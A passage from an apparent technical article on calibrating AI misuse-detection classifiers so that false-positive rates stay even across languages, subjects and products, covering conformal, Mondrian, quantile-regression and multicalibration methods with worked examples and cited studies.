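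Targets as low as those of deployed systems require much more calibration data. An operator who wanted an FPR of 0.1% in each combination of 20 languages and 10 subjects would need at least 999 benign requests in each of 200 groups, or nearly 200,000 in total. With this minimum, each group's threshold is its highest calibration score, and the realised FPR could be more than three times the target.

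When a group's calibration sample is just above the minimum size, its expected FPR can fall below the target. With a 1% target and between 99 and 198 requests, the threshold is the highest score, so the expected FPR falls from 1% to 0.5% as the sample grows. At 199 requests, the threshold becomes the second-highest score and the expected FPR returns to 1%. Aldirawi and Guo show that no deterministic rule that ignores the order of the calibration data can avoid this shortfall in general. A small group can therefore have a stricter threshold and a lower catch rate than the operator intended, purely because of rounding.

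These limits discourage very fine groups, but an operator needs them if false positives concentrate on, say, medical questions in Amharic. In the extreme case, the guarantee has to hold for each individual request, whatever the distribution of the data. Vovk proves that if requests practically never repeat word for word, a detector with this guarantee could flag any given request, harmful or benign, with a probability of at most α, so its catch rate would be no higher than its target FPR.

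### A test on phishing emails

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured how conformal calibration affects working classifiers. These classifiers detect phishing and spam emails rather than AI misuse, but the problem has the same form: a classifier scores each input and compares the score with a threshold, and in normal use a large majority of inputs are harmless.

The team compared two ways of aiming for a 1% FPR. In the first, they tuned the threshold on a validation set of legitimate and malicious emails. In the second, they applied the conformal rule to 2,000 separate legitimate emails. They tested three classifiers on 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 malicious emails. They trained BERT, a small language model, for the task, and prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to give the probability that an email was phishing.

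| Classifier | Distinct scores | FPR, tuned threshold | FPR, conformal | Catch rate, tuned threshold | Catch rate, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the conformal threshold cut false positives by four fifths but doubled the share of malicious emails that got through, from 6.2% to 12.5%. Bista and colleagues note that a conformal threshold doesn't make a classifier any better at telling malicious emails from legitimate ones.

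The two prompted models do poorly because they give few distinct scores. Claude Sonnet 4 gave round numbers such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, so large blocks of emails share a score and the threshold can only move past a whole block at a time. Raising its target FPR from 1% to 5% changed nothing because the next block was too big. For the same reason, GPT-4o's FPR was a tenth of the target, and it missed many more attacks as a result. Averaging three varied answers from GPT-4o gave 105 distinct scores and a catch rate of 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%. A guard model that gives a rounded confidence would probably have the same problem.

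The comparison may overstate the conformal method's advantage. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so a threshold set for a 1% FPR should have flagged at most 17 of them. A threshold with a true FPR of 4% would flag about 68. That difference is too large to be due to chance, which suggests that the tuning procedure handled tied scores badly or that the validation emails differed from the test emails. An ordinary quantile threshold that handled ties properly might have done almost as well.

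ConformalGuard controls a single false-positive rate for all legitimate email, and Bista and colleagues say they don't guarantee fairness between subgroups. The invented service with an FPR of 1% overall but 25% among security requests would pass its test.

One of their robustness checks suggests how much separate thresholds would help. Legitimate emails came from two main collections, Enron and SpamAssassin. BERT flagged 2.1% of legitimate SpamAssassin emails (about 17 of 801) when its threshold was calibrated on Enron emails, and 1.1% (about 9) when it was calibrated on SpamAssassin emails. GPT-4o's FPR on Enron emails fell from 1.7% to 0.1% when the calibration emails also came from Enron. Calibrating each source on its own data is what the Mondrian method does, although the team didn't present the check that way. They also didn't report catch rates by source.

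Bista and colleagues also bound how much the FPR can rise when later data differ from the calibration data. If the two distributions of legitimate emails differ by a total variation distance of ε, the expected FPR is at most α + ε. A distance of 0.05 means roughly that 5% of the traffic has been replaced. With a 1% target, that could raise the FPR to 6% if all the new traffic scored high.

### Use in misuse detection

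No published misuse detector appears to set Mondrian thresholds by language or subject. Aziz and colleagues set a threshold for each language, but not by this method. The closest conformal work on jailbreaks groups the attacks rather than the benign requests. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt in a stream of attacks with every known attack method, using a separate conformal p-value for each method, and raises an alarm when no known method fits the recent prompts. A false alarm in this system means mistaking a familiar attack for a new one, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often ordinary users' requests are wrongly flagged.

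*GridAnchor* (2026) is closer in form to the method described here. It checks statements made by AI agents that help run energy systems, and calibrates separately on clean statements in each of six classes, such as demand forecasts and voltage claims. Replacing the classes with languages and the clean statements with benign requests would give the same method.

Other language technology uses separate thresholds without the conformal adjustment. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents a translation system for 1,600 languages, sets a threshold for added toxicity in each translation direction, aiming for an FPR of about 5% on sentences known to be harmless. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) tests detectors of hidden marks in AI-written text with either per-language thresholds or one global threshold. It treats the global threshold as the main case because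 a deployed service would use one shared detector.

The closest example with user groups is in toxicity detection. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a generalisation of the Mondrian method to online comments, with 16 groups defined by whether a comment is toxic and which of eight demographic attributes it mentions. The original Mondrian method can't handle these groups because they overlap: one comment can mention both a religion and a gender.

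## Groups that are small or overlap

A nurse who writes in Swahili and uses a coding product to build a dosage calculator belongs to three groups, defined by language, subject and product. To use the Mondrian method, an operator would have to give every combination of groups its own threshold. With 20 languages, 10 subject domains and 5 products, there would be 1,000 combinations, most with very little data. Suppose 0.5% of benign requests are in Swahili, 8% are medical and 20% come from the coding product, and these traits are independent. A calibration set of 100,000 benign requests would contain about 8 like the nurse's, far below the minimum of 99 for a 1% target.

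Some methods pool data from several small groups. Others calculate the nurse's threshold from separate adjustments for language, subject and product, so they need enough data only for each of the 35 broad groups.

### Clustering groups with similar scores

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, developed a clustering method for image classifiers with up to 1,000 classes and few labelled examples of each. They suggest that it could work for other kinds of group too. Applied to benign requests, it would work as follows:

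1. Split the calibration set into two parts.
2. In the first part, describe each group by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median, the 90th percentile and the quantile that matches the target FPR.
3. Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to put groups with similar quantiles together. Groups with more data count for more.
4. In the second part, pool the scores within each cluster and set one conformal threshold per cluster.
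5. Give any group that was too small to cluster a threshold based on all the data in the second part.

The expected FPR is within the target α for each cluster, but not necessarily for each group in it. Suppose the shares of any two groups' scores that fall below a given value differ by at most ε, whatever the value. Then each group's expected FPR is at most α + ε. This is a weak guarantee when α is 1%, because an ε of 0.05 allows an FPR of 6%. The actual FPR may be much lower than this bound. If a cluster contained equal numbers of requests from the main traffic and the shifted group in the first section's example, a 1% threshold for the cluster would flag about 0.1% of the main traffic and 1.9% of the shifted group.

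In the image experiments, an error meant leaving the correct class out of a set of possible answers, and the target error rate was 10%. With a single threshold on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the set included the correct class for 99.2% of flamingos but only 50.8% of water jugs. The table shows how far a class's error rate was from the target on average, in percentage points, for one common type of score.

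| Average calibration examples per class | Single threshold | Separate thresholds | Clustered thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Clustering helped most with 20 to 50 examples per class. With 10 examples, separate thresholds were worse than a single threshold, and they were so lenient that the average answer included 354 of the 1,000 classes. A detector with thresholds that lenient would miss most misuse.

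These sample sizes depend on the 10% target. The clustering step needs a finite value for the quantile that matches the target, which requires at least 9 examples at a 10% target and 99 at 1%. At a 1% target, the nurse's combination would go straight to the fallback in step 5 and get the same threshold as everyone else. The method is better suited to groups with a few hundred requests, whose own thresholds can be calculated but would be very noisy. An operator could cluster smaller groups by their medians alone, but groups with similar medians may have very different high scores, and the high scores determine the FPR.

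Rafe and Das describe a simpler kind of pooling in their survey study, which blends each group's own threshold with the global one:

blended threshold = w × group threshold + (1 − w) × global threshold

The weight w grows with group size and ranged from 0.39 to 0.88 in the data. Blending makes small groups' thresholds less noisy but gives up the guarantee for each group. In the shifted group, the correct threshold is 3.33 and the global one is 2.33. A weight of 0.39 gives a threshold of 2.72 and an FPR of 4.3%, compared with 9.2% under the global threshold.

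### Falling back to broader groups

An operator can also arrange groups in a tree and use a broader group's threshold when a narrow one has too little data. Salem, Pontes and colleagues do this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Their system decides whether a language model should answer a question or abstain, and it limits the share of answers that are wrong. The procedure is:

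1. Put all questions at the top of the tree, subjects below that, and difficulty levels within each subject. Remove groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions.
2. Divide the accepted chance of failure, 5%, equally among the remaining groups.
3. Starting with the narrowest groups, find the loosest threshold at which an upper confidence limit on the error rate is at most 10%. Some groups may have no such threshold.
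4. Calibrate each broader group only on the questions that the narrower groups within it left unanswered.
5. For a new question, try the narrowest group's threshold first and then each broader one, and abstain if none of them allows an answer.

If each level of the tree has its own calibration data, there is at least a 95% chance that every group with a threshold has an error rate of at most 10% on the questions it handles. A group without a threshold has no guarantee of its own. It contributes to the average of a broader group, so its own error rate could be much higher.

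In 500 random splits of a set of school science questions, a single threshold exceeded the 10% limit 11% of the time for Qwen3 and 9% for Llama 3.1. The tree never exceeded it for either model, but the share of questions answered fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3, from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama, and from 29.4% to 8.4% for a third model, Gemma 3. Similarly, a misuse detector with a limit on false positives would miss more misuse.

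Salem and colleagues also tested a change in the mix of questions. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half the test questions hard. A single threshold exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3 and 32% for Llama. Separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels never exceeded it, even without the tree. These groups had roughly 200 calibration questions each, so the experiment provides little evidence about very small groups. On a harder benchmark with 57 subjects, the models answered less than 2% of questions.

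A tree also doesn't solve overlap. If the nurse's combination had too little data, the system might use the threshold for Swahili medical requests, and if that group was also too small, the one for all Swahili requests. The nurse would then lose any adjustment for medicine. If the operator put subjects above languages in the tree, the nurse could lose the adjustment for Swahili instead.

A service that adds a language missing from its calibration set needs a different approach, such as hierarchical conformal prediction. This method treats languages as random draws from a larger population, and its guarantee holds on average over the languages that might be added. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the method is conservative when there are few groups, because it has to calibrate at a level of 1 − α plus (1 − α)/K, where K is the number of calibration groups.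 With a 1% target and 20 languages, that level is about 104%, so the threshold is infinite. A finite threshold would require at least 99 languages, however many requests each one had. The paper extends the method to use a few observations from the new group.

### Writing a threshold as a sum

The simplest way to handle overlap is to calculate a threshold for each broad group and give each request the highest threshold among its groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of this rule. The rule keeps every group's expected FPR within the target, but often far below it, so the detector misses more misuse than necessary.

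Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, instead add up a term for each group that a request belongs to:

threshold = b₀ + b₁ × [Swahili] + b₂ × [medical] + b₃ × [coding product] + …

Each bracket is 1 if the request belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The nurse's threshold is b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃. The full formula has 35 group terms instead of 1,000 separate thresholds, and every Swahili request, whatever its subject, helps to estimate the Swahili term.

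The method chooses all the terms together by quantile regression on benign requests. For a request with score s and threshold t, the loss is

(1 − α) × (s − t) if s is above t, and α × (t − s) otherwise

The best terms are those with the lowest total loss. Suppose F benign Swahili requests score above their thresholds and P score below. Raising the Swahili term slightly reduces the loss by 1 − α for each of the F requests and increases it by α for each of the P requests, per unit of change. At the minimum, these effects cancel out:

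(1 − α) × F = α × P, and therefore F / (F + P) = α

The FPR among Swahili requests is therefore α in the calibration data, apart from a small error from scores exactly on the threshold. The same argument applies to the medical term, so the fit has to satisfy both conditions at once, even though some requests belong to both groups.

In an invented example, a detector scores 100,000 benign requests with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Writing in Swahili raises the mean score by 1, and so does asking about medicine, but doing both raises it by 3. The best-fitting threshold is 2.32, plus 1.27 for each group the request belongs to.

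| Benign requests | Number | Mean score | Threshold | Flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91,000 | 0 | 2.32 | 931 | 1.0% |
| Swahili only | 4,000 | 1 | 3.59 | 19 | 0.5% |
| Medical only | 4,000 | 1 | 3.59 | 19 | 0.5% |
| Both | 1,000 | 3 | 4.87 | 31 | 3.1% |

The detector flags 50 of the 5,000 Swahili requests and 50 of the 5,000 medical requests, so both groups have an FPR of 1%. Within each group, a low rate for most requests offsets a high rate for the overlap. If being both Swahili and medical had raised the mean score by 2, the sum of the separate effects, every row would have had an FPR of 1%. The operator could correct the overlap's FPR by adding a term for Swahili medical requests, if there were enough of them to estimate it.

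Jung and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 overlapping groups, 15,000 calibration points and a 10% error target. The method's error rates were very close to the target in every group, whereas using the highest threshold gave rates well below it in nearly all of them. They found similar results when predicting Americans' incomes, with groups defined by race and sex.

### Including the new request in the fit

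A fit to limited calibration data partly reflects chance features of that data, so the false-positive rate on new requests can exceed the target. In *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès found error rates noticeably above the target in simulations with one group term for every 10 or 20 calibration points.

Their remedy is to add the new request to the calibration data before fitting. A misuse detector has already scored the request, so it can fit the terms with that score included and flag the request if the score is above its fitted threshold. A benign request is exchangeable with the calibration requests, and the fit treats them all alike, so its chance of being flagged is at most α in each group.

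For independent requests with continuous scores, the expected FPR in a group is between α − d/m and α, where d is the number of group terms and m is roughly the number of calibration requests from that group. With 35 terms and 35,000 requests from the group, a 1% target guarantees an expected FPR between 0.9% and 1%. With 1,000 requests, the lower limit is below zero, so the FPR could be near zero and the catch rate very low. A randomised version achieves exactly 1% on average, but the same borderline request may pass on one attempt and be flagged on the next.

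Refitting 35 terms for every request would be slow on live traffic. Gibbs and colleagues give a faster method that updates an existing fit, though it still requires some calculation for each request.

### Partial membership

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, by Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, returns to a single fit for all requests. Its groups can overlap and, like Mondrian groups, can depend on the label as well as the input.

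Membership can also be fractional. If a system estimates a 60% probability that a message comes from a Tamil speaker and 40% that it comes from an English speaker, the message's threshold includes 60% of the Tamil term and 40% of the English term. With a base of 2.33, a Tamil term of 1 and an English term of 0, the threshold would be 2.93. This is useful when an operator cannot observe a trait directly, such as whether a user is a nurse.

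The guarantee then applies to the real groups, but only if the probabilities are correct and account for everything that affects the detector's score. Suppose a language identifier gives each of a set of short messages a 60% probability of coming from a Tamil speaker, but Tamil speakers wrote nearly all of the messages that the detector scored high. The fit would attribute too many of the high scores to English speakers and set the Tamil term too low.

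The error bound for a group is also inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. With 100,000 calibration requests, a 1% FPR target and 95% confidence, one part of the bound alone allows an error of about 18 percentage points for a group with 5% of the data. Actual errors are probably much smaller, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the 1% target will hold.

In the test on toxic comments above, the method had the smallest average error when each group had more than about 500 calibration comments. With 250 per group, it did worse than a method that only separated toxic from non-toxic comments. It came closest to the target in groups with more than 2,000 comments. In another test, the researchers predicted incomes in 31 US states without giving the system each person's state. With 4,000 calibration records from each state, the average error stayed stable as they added states.

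### Why someone has to choose the groups

Vovk's result shows that no useful detector can guarantee its FPR for every possible request, so an operator cannot use such a guarantee to avoid choosing groups. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain why. For any request that a detector would normally flag, there could be a service where that exact request is benign and makes up one in a billion requests. A calibration set of 10,000 requests would almost certainly not contain it, so the operator could not tell this service from one where the request is never benign. A guarantee that holds for every distribution must hold for this service too, so the detector can flag the request with a probability of at most about α. The same limit applies to every other request, including real misuse.

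A more modest aim would be to guarantee a maximum FPR in every group above a certain size, without listing the groups. Suppose the limit is 1% for every possible group that makes up at least 2% of benign traffic. One such group consists of all the benign requests that the detector flags, plus enough others to reach 2%. Its FPR is the overall FPR divided by 0.02, so the overall FPR can be at most 0.02%. In the first section's main traffic, that would reduce the catch rate from 95% to about 68%. For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues prove more generally that essentially no method that works for every distribution can do better than applying a much stricter target to everyone.

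Useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups. Barber and colleagues measure a collection's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of data points that its groups can divide in every possible way. Their impossibility result applies when the VC dimension is more than twice the number of calibration points. A list of 35 groups has a VC dimension of at most 5.

Groups that nobody lists have no such protection. Swahili-speaking vets, for example, could have a very high FPR even if Swahili requests as a whole meet their target. An unlisted group may still benefit if it resembles a listed one. Gibbs and colleagues computed prediction intervals for crime rates in US communities. They controlled how often the intervals missed the true rate on average, weighting communities by the share of residents in each of four racial groups in turn. This also brought error rates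 closer to the target in the communities where each group's share was highest, although those communities weren't listed. But they estimated that the intervals would miss too often in communities with older populations, and they had not required exact control for age.

### False discoveries

An operator can look for missing groups by measuring the FPR in many possible groups, but some will have high measured rates by chance. Suppose the true FPR is 1% in all 1,000 combinations of language, subject and product, and the operator tests 500 benign requests from each. About 31 combinations will have a measured FPR of 2% or more, and the highest will usually be at least 2.6%. Someone who looks only at the highest rate could easily conclude, wrongly, that the detector treats that group unfairly.

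The Bonferroni correction limits false discoveries by dividing the accepted chance of one by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false discovery below 5% across all 1,000 combinations means investigating only those with at least 17 flags, a measured rate of 3.4% or more. This makes real problems harder to find. A combination with a true FPR of 3%, three times the target, would reach 17 flags only about a third of the time.

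The same problem affects thresholds. When Salem and colleagues removed the correction on the benchmark with 57 subjects, the share of trials that exceeded their error limit rose from 0.6% to 14.0%. With or without the correction, however, the models answered too few questions to be practical.

If the operator can collect more data, it can use the first search only to choose which combinations to test again on new requests. If all 1,000 combinations really had an FPR of 1%, only about one of the 31 chosen would reach 2% again.

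## Multicalibration and what it does not equalise

The methods described so far keep a detector's scores and change its thresholds. Multicalibration changes the scores instead, so that a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of misuse whatever the request's language, subject or product. A single threshold on these scores still generally flags different shares of harmless requests in different groups, because groups differ in how common misuse is and in how well the detector separates it from harmless requests.

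### Calibration within every group

A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 20% of the requests it scores at 0.2 are harmful. A detector can be calibrated on its traffic as a whole but miscalibrated in every group. Suppose half the requests scored at 0.2 are medical and half are about security. If none of the medical requests and 40% of the security requests are harmful, then 20% are harmful overall, which matches the score.

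Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to rule this out. The operator chooses a collection of groups and a tolerance α, and the scores must satisfy

|share of harmful requests among those in group g with score v − v| ≤ α

for every group g in the collection and every score level v. The groups can overlap, so the Swahili-speaking nurse's request counts towards the Swahili, medical and coding-product groups at once. The original definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because some score levels contain too few requests to check.

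Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024) prove in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* that when group membership is uncertain, calibrating for all plausible groupings at once can work even if the groups are too similar to identify reliably.

Calibration within a group doesn't make a detector good at finding misuse there. If 2% of security requests are harmful, a detector that scores every security request at 0.02 is perfectly calibrated for security but doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a lender that assigns everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying, which hurts the members who would repay. Their remedy is to require calibration within finer groups too. If debugging requests are their own group and only 0.1% of them are harmful, a detector with a small enough tolerance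 for calibration error can't score them all at 0.02.

### The patching algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues achieve multicalibration by correcting an existing detector's scores. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the scores into levels, such as tenths.
2. For each group and score level, compare the average score with the share of labelled requests that are harmful.
3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift the scores of those requests by the size of the gap. This is called a patch.
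4. Repeat until no gap is larger than the tolerance.

Suppose a calibration set contains 2,000 requests with a score of 0.3, of which 600 are harmful. The detector is calibrated at this score overall. But 500 of the requests are in Swahili, and only 50 of those (10%) are harmful. The algorithm therefore lowers the scores of these 500 requests from 0.3 to 0.1.

The patch makes the scores more accurate, as measured by squared error. If a harmful request counts as 1 and a benign one as 0, the squared differences from the scores for the 500 requests add up to 50 × 0.7² + 450 × 0.3² = 65 before the patch and 50 × 0.9² + 450 × 0.1² = 45 afterwards. With a threshold of 0.25, the patch would also remove 450 false positives, but the detector would miss 50 harmful requests that it used to catch.

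The patch reveals that the 1,500 requests still at 0.3 are scored too low. Of these, 550 (37%) are harmful, so the algorithm has to raise their scores in a later round. Moving the Swahili requests to 0.1 may also make that score miscalibrated for another group, such as medical requests.

The process still has to end, because every patch lowers the squared error by a minimum amount. If a request has label y and score v, shifting its score by d changes its squared error by

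(y − v)² − (y − v − d)² = 2d(y − v) − d²

The algorithm sets d to the average of y − v among the patched requests, so the average reduction is 2d² − d² = d². In the example, the total reduction is 500 × 0.2² = 20, from 65 to 45. If the algorithm only patches sets that contain at least a share m of the data and have a gap larger than α, each patch lowers the mean squared error by more than m × α². The mean squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(m × α²) patches. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for sampling error in the observed frequencies.

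An operator can score new requests by saving the patches as a list and applying them in order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes. Some detectors may need few patches. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that models with low prediction error are often calibrated within groups without separate correction. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites a finding by Hansen and colleagues that multicalibration has limited effect on tabular data. But a misuse detector trained mostly on English is less likely to be calibrated in Burmese before patching.

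### Why calibrated scores give unequal false-positive rates

A group's FPR depends on its base rate, which is the share of its requests that are harmful. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the exact relationship:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × catch rate

Here p is the base rate, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. For example, suppose a group sends 100,000 requests with a base rate of 0.1%, and the detector has a catch rate of 80% and a PPV of 50%. It catches 80 of the 100 harmful requests. Since half of its flags are wrong, it also flags 80 of the 99,900 benign requests, an FPR of 0.08%.

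In a group of the same size with a base rate of 2%, the detector catches 1,600 of 2,000 harmful requests and wrongly flags 1,600 of 98,000 benign ones. The FPR is 1.6%, about 20 times the other group's 0.08%, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the detector catches the same share of misuse. Matching that lower rate would require a PPV of 95% at the same catch rate, or a catch rate of 4% at the same PPV.

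A calibrated detector with a single threshold usually won't have the same PPV in every group because, as Chouldechova points out, PPV also depends on how far above the threshold the flagged scores lie. The next table shows this for the normally distributed groups from the first section, after perfect calibration within each group. The detector flags every request with a probability of misuse above 0.37%, a threshold at which it flags 1% of benign requests in the main traffic. The last row has the same score distributions as the main traffic but 20 times as much misuse.

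| Group | Base rate | FPR | Catch rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main traffic | 0.1% | 1.0% | 95% | 8.7% |
| Shifted | 0.1% | 1.0% | 95% | 8.7% |
| Overlapping | 0.1% | 4.9% | 64% | 1.3% |
| More misuse | 2% | 5.8% | 99% | 26% |

Calibration completely corrects the shifted group, whose FPR was 9.2% with a single threshold on the original scores. It leaves the overlapping group with an FPR nearly five times that of the main traffic, even though their base rates are equal. The detector's predictions are less certain for that group, so more of its benign requests have a probability above 0.37%.

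Calibration creates the FPR difference in the last group. A single threshold on the original scores would give this group the same 1% FPR as the main traffic. Once the scores account for the base rate, the group's FPR rises to 5.8%. An operator who wants equal FPRs has to control them directly, for example with separate thresholds. However, a single threshold on calibrated probabilities catches the most misuse for a given overall FPR.

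Chouldechova derived the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, which scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's developer replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. These findings are compatible because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. With equal PPVs and catch rates, those base rates would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also identified a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend, which widened the gap.

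### The impossibility results

Chouldechova's formula implies that a detector can't have the same PPV, catch rate and FPR in two groups with different base rates, unless it never flags a benign request and so has an FPR of zero in both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. Applied to misuse detection, their three conditions are:

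- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Benign requests have the same average score in each group.
- Harmful requests have the same average score in each group.

The proof takes a few lines. If a group's scores are calibrated, they add up to its number of harmful requests. Let x be the average score of the group's benign requests and y the average score of its harmful ones. Then

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

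If two groups have different base rates but the same average scores for benign and for harmful requests, a detector can be calibrated in both groups only if it predicts perfectly, scoring every benign request 0 and every harmful request 1. If a calibrated detector gives harmful requests an average score of 0.6 in both groups, benign requests must average about 0.0004 in a group with a base rate of 0.1% and about 0.008 in a group with a base rate of 2%.

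The three conditions can therefore all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that they can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three, for example by giving every request the same score, but a useful detector may still violate them. The overlapping group in the table has the same base rate as the main traffic but a higher FPR.

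Neither result prevents an operator from equalising the FPR alone. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a calibrated score can lead a rational decision-maker to decisions with equal error rates without treating the groups differently. This doesn't contradict Chouldechova, because a calibrated score can have a different PPV in each group. But equalising error rates generally makes decisions less accurate than they could be.

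In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when an operator keeps scores calibrated and equalises only one kind of error. They measured false positives by the average score of benign cases, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. Their method makes the detector worse for the group with lower errors by replacing a random selection of that group's scores with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, but the method discards information about individual cases, and they prove that no alternative does better. They call the result unsatisfactory and suggest that operators may have to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

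Even this method can fail when misuse is rare. In the example above, benign requests have an average score of 0.04% in one group and 0.8% in the other. Replacing every score in the first group with its base rate would raise that group's average only to 0.1%. The two averages can be equal only if the detector improves so much in the second group that harmful requests there score at least 95% on average.

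Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal false-positive rates don't necessarily indicate discrimination. They imagine a forecast that gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. With a threshold of 50%, the forecast wrongly predicts rain on both of the first city's dry days and on none of the second city's eight. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, so the forecast was as good as possible in both cities.

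The analogy with weather forecasts leaves out the harm to people who are wrongly flagged. A security engineer with a harmless request is refused an answer because other people misuse the model for similar work. Kleinberg and colleagues cite this unfairness as the reason for wanting average scores to be equal across groups for people in the negative class, who have done nothing to deserve higher ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that equalising error rates is sometimes the right policy, for example to correct for historical discrimination. Which policy suits a misuse detector depends on whether the operator cares more about giving harmless users equal access or about treating equally risky requests alike.

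### Experiments on language models

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration to the probability that a language model's answer is correct. A model might be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, yet calibrated on average. Questions don't come already sorted into groups, so the researchers grouped them by clustering the prompts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

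Their algorithm patches the combination of group and score level that contributes most to the squared error. Some of these combinations contain very few examples, so patching them can fit chance patterns. Detommaso and colleagues reduced this problem by patching everything above or below a score level at once, which gives each patch more data. They reported substantially better calibration and accuracy than existing methods.

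*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, October 2026) extended this work by creating groups from a model's written reasoning as well as from the topic of the question. A second model, Gemma 4, read each reasoning trace and answered ten questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim.

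One of their examples shows how errors can cancel within a topic. After calibration by topic, Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of computer security questions had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning contained several serious candidate answers and 90.6% when it didn't, while average confidence was about 76% in both cases.

The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, the original confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.233. Ordinary calibration, which uses no groups, reduced it to 0.137. Calibrating with topic groups reduced it to 0.127, and using both topic and reasoning groups reduced it to 0.112. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary calibration. Across four question-answering benchmarks, adding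 reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%.

Fedorova and colleagues also tested the method on safety violations. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge, as a guard model does, whether stored responses from the BeaverTails safety benchmark were unsafe. They added five questions about Qwen3-8B's safety reasoning, such as whether it had described a concrete way the response could cause harm. The evaluation set contained 4,680 examples. The topic errors in the table are mean squared gaps between predicted and observed frequencies.

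| Groups used for calibration | Brier score | Average topic error | Worst topic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 |
| Topics | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Reasoning, 15 questions | 0.108 | 0.016 | 0.177 |
| Topics and reasoning, 10 questions | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Topics and reasoning, 15 questions | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 |

Topic groups produced nearly all of the improvement. Calibrating on reasoning groups alone gave almost the same Brier score but a much larger error in the worst topic, so a better overall score did not ensure a small error in topics that the calibration left out.

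Adding the five safety questions improved the Brier score slightly, but the worst topic's error rose from 0.062 to 0.106. The standard errors were about 0.02 each, so the rise could be due to chance. An error of 0.106 corresponds to a typical gap of about 33 percentage points between predicted and observed frequencies. Some of that gap is probably sampling noise, because a small topic has only a few examples at each score level. Even so, scores in the worst topic may be much less reliable than the average topic error of 0.010 suggests.

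The study didn't report false-positive rates, so it can't show whether the unsafe-response detector flagged harmless responses more evenly. Unsafe responses must have been common in the data. If only 0.1% had been unsafe, a detector that always predicted 0.1% would have had a Brier score of 0.001, far better than any in the table.

### When misuse is rare

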